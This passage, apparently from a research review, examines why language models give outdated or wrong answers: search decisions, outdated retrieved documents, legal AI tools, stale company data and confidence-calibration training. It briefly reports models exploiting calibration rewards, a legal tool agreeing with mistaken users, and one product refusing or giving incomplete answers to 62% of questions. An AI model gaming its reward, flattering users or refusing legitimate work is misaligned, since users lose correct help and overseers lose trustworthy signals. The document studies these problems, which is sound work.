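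Overconfidence could explain the skipped searches. A model that strongly recalls a company's previous chief executive has no obvious reason to look up the name. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's confidence, calculated from its token probabilities, was the best predictor of whether it would decline to answer. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or decline. If models decide whether to search in a similar way, an outdated answer recalled with 90% confidence would usually go unchecked. This is an inference, because the experiment tested declining rather than searching, and Kale's figures do not show how confident the models were when they skipped a search.

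Models can partly predict when they need to search. When GPT-5-mini chose not to search for an older fact, it was right 94% of the time, compared with 52% across all the older questions when it had no search. Its choices about when to search were much less useful for facts that had changed recently, where the answer it had learned was once correct.

*Search Wisely* (2025) calls a missed search "under-search" and a needless one "over-search". Its training method gave a model with 3 billion parameters 7.33% fewer under-searches and 1.21% fewer over-searches than strong alternatives. A test has to measure both, because a model could avoid every under-search by always searching. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) measures both in five commercial models. Models gain points for searching when a question is about news from 17–18 November 2025, and lose points for answering from memory.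 When they should already know the answer, they gain points for answering correctly without a search and lose points for searching.

### Writing the query and choosing a source

A model that searches can still miss the relevant documents if it writes a poor query. Kale had two annotators examine wrong answers that followed a search. For Sonnet 4.6, 60% of the failures on older facts came from a bad query, 23% from poor or outdated sources, and 17% from failing to use good information it had found. On recent changes, the share due to sources rose to 40%, presumably because many web pages still gave the old answer.

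In five of the six agents tested in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), most errors occurred because the agent never found the evidence it needed. The paper also attributes these failures to the agents' queries, not the search engine.

Kale also tested the models without letting them decide whether to search. Software ran a Google search for every question about a recent change, and the model answered from a summary of the top two results. Accuracy rose to 85–91%, with GPT-5 going from 71% to 91%. The two set-ups used different search systems, so better search results may explain some of the gain.

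According to Kale, search also makes models overconfident. Sonnet 4.6's expected calibration error (ECE) on older facts rose from 0.08 without search to 0.21 with it. But overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE of 0.21, because Sonnet was right 87% of the time with search, so its average confidence could exceed its accuracy by at most 13 percentage points. Either it was underconfident about some answers or the figures contain a mistake.

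### When old documents overrule correct knowledge

A search can also return a document that was correct when written but is now outdated. For *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals of official positions in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. In one, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, after it had led judges to defer to federal agencies for four decades. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly from memory and added a document that supported the old position.

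When given the document without instructions on how to use it, a Qwen model got 37% of these questions wrong and a Llama model got 30% wrong. When the prompt told them to follow the document if it conflicted with their training, the figures rose to 75% and 66%. GPT-5.5 had answered 83 medical questions correctly, but it got 74 of them wrong when given a single outdated document.

The higher figures partly measure how well the models obeyed the prompt. The instruction is realistic, though. Prior and colleagues, for example, told models to rely only on the German legal texts provided. It also does no harm when the documents are current, and the open models followed current documents in 97–100% of trials. This is strong evidence that outdated knowledge causes errors that the right text can remove, but it also shows that removing them depends heavily on finding that text.

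Ahmed and colleagues gave four open models an old document and a question dated either before or after the document's position was reversed. Changing the date had only a small effect on the answers. But when the prompt also stated when the old position had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. The smaller versions of both models improved less.

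A search system that labels the 2018 obesity guideline as replaced should therefore work better for the doctor in Seoul than one that shows only its publication date, but someone has to maintain those labels. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher. This reduced the share of spoiled answers by 4.6–10.0 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but it could favour the outdated document when they were wrong.

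Models can also make the opposite mistake and keep an outdated answer even when the search results contain the new one. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) documents this in a commercial model with web search, which sometimes cited pages that contradicted its answer. Retrieval therefore works only if the model relies on current documents and disregards outdated ones.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers were among the first to market retrieval as a fix for hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these publishers' products with 202 questions between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not support.

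Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17% of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which had no legal database, hallucinated on 43%, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval thus appears to have removed between about a quarter and 60% of the hallucinations. The comparison may exaggerate the benefit, because GPT-4 was instructed not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. All these results are for 2024 products, and Lexis+ AI's answers were already changing during the study.

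Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each product had found, so they could estimate what had gone wrong. A wrong answer could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
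| The model agreed with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search would have helped Lexis+ AI most. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal law, it used a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw's tool more often found useful documents but misread them, several times stating the opposite of what a court had decided.

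Some of the hallucinations stated outdated law even though the product had the newer information. Ask Practical Law AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. All three articles it cited discussed the change, and one had the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. Lexis+ AI presented a rule on car searches as valid and cited the decision that had overruled it.

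### When the database is out of date

Companies often let models answer from stored copies of company data, which someone has to refresh. *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) simulates a company that manages software licences. Employees join and leave, licences change hands, prices rise and contracts come up for renewal. The simulation records every change, so the researchers could check each wrong answer against the data as it stood when the system last copied it. If the answer was correct for that older data, they counted it as stale.

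The system refreshed licence assignments and staff records daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. The researchers first copied the data either one day or 28 days before asking the questions. The table shows how many of 180 answers were stale in each case.

| | Copied 1 day earlier | Copied 28 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled refreshes on | 7 | 4 |
| Scheduled refreshes off | 7 | 45 |

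Switching off the refreshes made no difference after one day, because none were due yet. After 28 days, it added 41 stale answers and cut overall accuracy from 65.0% to 36.7%. The same model answered the same questions in both cases, and it could not have learned an invented company's records in training. The additional stale answers therefore came from the old copies, not from anything outdated the model had learned in training.

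Whether data causes errors depends on how often the facts change compared with how often the system updates its copy, not on age alone. With refreshes on, all four stale answers at 28 days involved prices, which were five days old. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused none, because contracts rarely changed. A law firm could likewise refresh tax thresholds before every budget and leave old court decisions alone, provided it tracks which ones later courts have overruled.

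The test used one model and synthetic data, so its error rates are weak evidence of the rates at real companies. The difference between 4 and 45 is large enough to show the effect of refreshing.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training that rewards only right answers does not reward a model for reporting doubt. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) added a penalty based on the model's stated confidence. The model gives a confidence p with each answer and earns 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then loses the squared difference between p and that result, which is the Brier score for a single answer.

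If the answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is

q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)]

= q² − (p − q)²

The last term is zero when p equals q, so the model scores best by reporting the true probability. The remaining term, q², is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so giving its best answer also raises the model's expected score. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 points on average if it states 60% confidence, but only about 0.24 if it states 95%.

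Some scoring rules that reward honest confidence fail when combined with a reward for correct answers. Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, minus a logarithmic penalty that grows without limit as its confidence in a wrong answer approaches 100%. A model that honestly reports 50% confidence then expects 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points. It could score higher, at zero, by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score but avoids this problem because it trains only the model's confidence in an answer it has already given.

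Damani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions with supporting paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model could not always know the answer. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, obscure facts, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, similar questions | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
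|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model rewarded only for correctness was wrong 37% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, which is what it would have if it stated almost 100% confidence in every answer. Adding the Brier score to the reward nearly eliminated the calibration error but hardly changed accuracy. This is good evidence that misjudged confidence is a separate cause, since the researchers corrected it without giving the model more knowledge. The model still answered 38% of the similar questions wrong, but its confidence now helped users identify which ones.

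About three quarters of the reduction in expected calibration error (ECE) carried over to the other question sets. An ECE of 0.21 is still high, and Damani and colleagues found that the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The published average also doesn't show how well the training worked on obscure facts, which most resemble specialist questions.

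The model's written analysis of its own doubts accounts for some of its improvement and most of the extra length of its answers. Answers to the similar questions averaged 249 tokens with the analysis, 113 without it, and 92 after ordinary training. Without the analysis, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09.

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* found that some models trained with combined rewards of this general kind learned to exploit them instead of answering as well as they could. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same Brier reward and also uses the confidence that a model expresses while reasoning.

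### Does the training carry over to medicine?

Researchers have begun to adapt these methods to medicine. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the reward from *Rewarding Doubt* to train an agent for clinical decisions. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues applied a Brier-based method to questions about medical images. They had the model answer each question ten times and trained its stated confidence to match the share it got right. They also blacked out some images and changed some answer options to teach the model to lower its confidence when it lacked evidence it needed.

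Calibration and discrimination can respond quite differently, as the results for Google's MedGemma-4B show. The researchers trained this model on only the first question set in the table.

| Question set | Accuracy after training | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (used for training) | 80.5% | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.63 → 0.93 |
| PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.53 → 0.64 |
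| MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.49 → 0.51 |

On the familiar set, the model's calibration became slightly worse, but it became much better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On MedXpertQA, the hardest set, its calibration error fell by almost three quarters, but its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stayed close to chance. The model had learned to be less confident about hard questions in general, but its confidence still could not help a doctor decide which answers to check.

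None of the other methods that Senoglu and colleagues tried usefully distinguished right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA either. A model that is right only a quarter of the time may have too little relevant knowledge to recognise its errors. If so, developers cannot fully correct its misjudged confidence without also supplying the missing knowledge.

### Correcting confidence after training

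An easier remedy leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its confidence figures afterwards. Someone marks a set of its answers as right or wrong and fits a curve that converts the model's confidence into its observed accuracy. If answers given at 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the software displays 70%.

Such a curve normally preserves the order of the answers. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested one common method on 22 combinations of model and task and found that the order was preserved in all of them. Rescaling can therefore remove overconfidence but cannot improve discrimination. A lawyer with time to check only the ten least certain answers would check the same ten after rescaling as before.

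A curve that rescales a model's confidence may also fail in a new field. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that rescaling worked well on mathematics questions when researchers could fit the curve to graded answers, but curves fitted to one dataset or model transferred unevenly to others. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) reported more success transferring curves between three datasets, especially when confidence was measured by whether repeated answers agreed in meaning. The safest course for a hospital or law firm is to grade some answers to its own questions and fit the curve to those.

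A model can also abstain when its repeated answers disagree, as in the consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested. With this check, GPT-5 lost about 7 right answers for every 30 wrong ones it avoided, so the check is worthwhile for that model if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. The check doesn't need marked answers or access to the model's weights, but it at least doubles the computation.

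None of these remedies would catch the recommendation of lorcaserin. A model can repeat it every time, so checking for consistency would not flag it. Rescaling and Brier-based training both depend on an answer key, and a key from 2019 would have marked lorcaserin as right and so supported high confidence in it. Probes for knowledge drift might help, but they need access to the model's activations. For most users, giving the model a current document is still the only practical way to correct the answer.

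### The cost of caution

Ask Practical Law AI shows that a cautious product can be unhelpful without its answers being any more reliable. It gave incomplete answers, including refusals, to 62% of the questions that Magesh and colleagues asked, mainly because it could search only articles by the publisher's own lawyers. It hallucinated on about one question in six, the same as Lexis+ AI. But of the questions it answered fully, it hallucinated on over 40%, compared with about 21% for Lexis+ AI.

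Declining to answer is useful only when the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. Google's latest models decline much more readily than its models from a year ago, but their AA-Omniscience scores do not show which changes in training caused this, or how many of the withheld answers would have been right.

Hedging every answer also does little to show which answers are wrong, even if the hedges are accurate on average. Senoglu and colleagues found that some competing methods achieved a low calibration error (ECE) by giving nearly every answer a confidence close to the model's average accuracy. On OmniMedVQA, one such method had an ECE of 0.05, compared with 0.184 for their own method. But its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.69, compared with 0.93 for theirs. A doctor using it would see a reasonable warning on almost every answer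 and would still have to check most of them.
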